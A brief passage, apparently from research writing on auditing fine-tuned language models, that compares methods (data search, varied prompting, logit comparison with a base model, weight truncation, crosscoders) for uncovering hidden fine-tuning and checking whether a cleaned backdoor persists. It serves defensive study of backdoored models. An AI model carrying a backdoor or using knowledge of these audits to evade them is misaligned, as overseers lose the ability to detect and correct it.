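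Many audits don't need a dictionary. Someone who has the training data should search it first, and someone without it should try a wide range of prompts, including ones in which the model writes the user's messages. If the base model is also available, the logit comparison takes little compute and can show what subject the fine-tuning concerned, and truncating the weights may undo a later round of training. A crosscoder is worth training when the auditor already has a particular behaviour in mind and wants to know whether the features behind it are still there. This is usually the case for someone who has cleaned a known backdoor, but even then, truncating the weights and retesting the trigger is a sensible first step.
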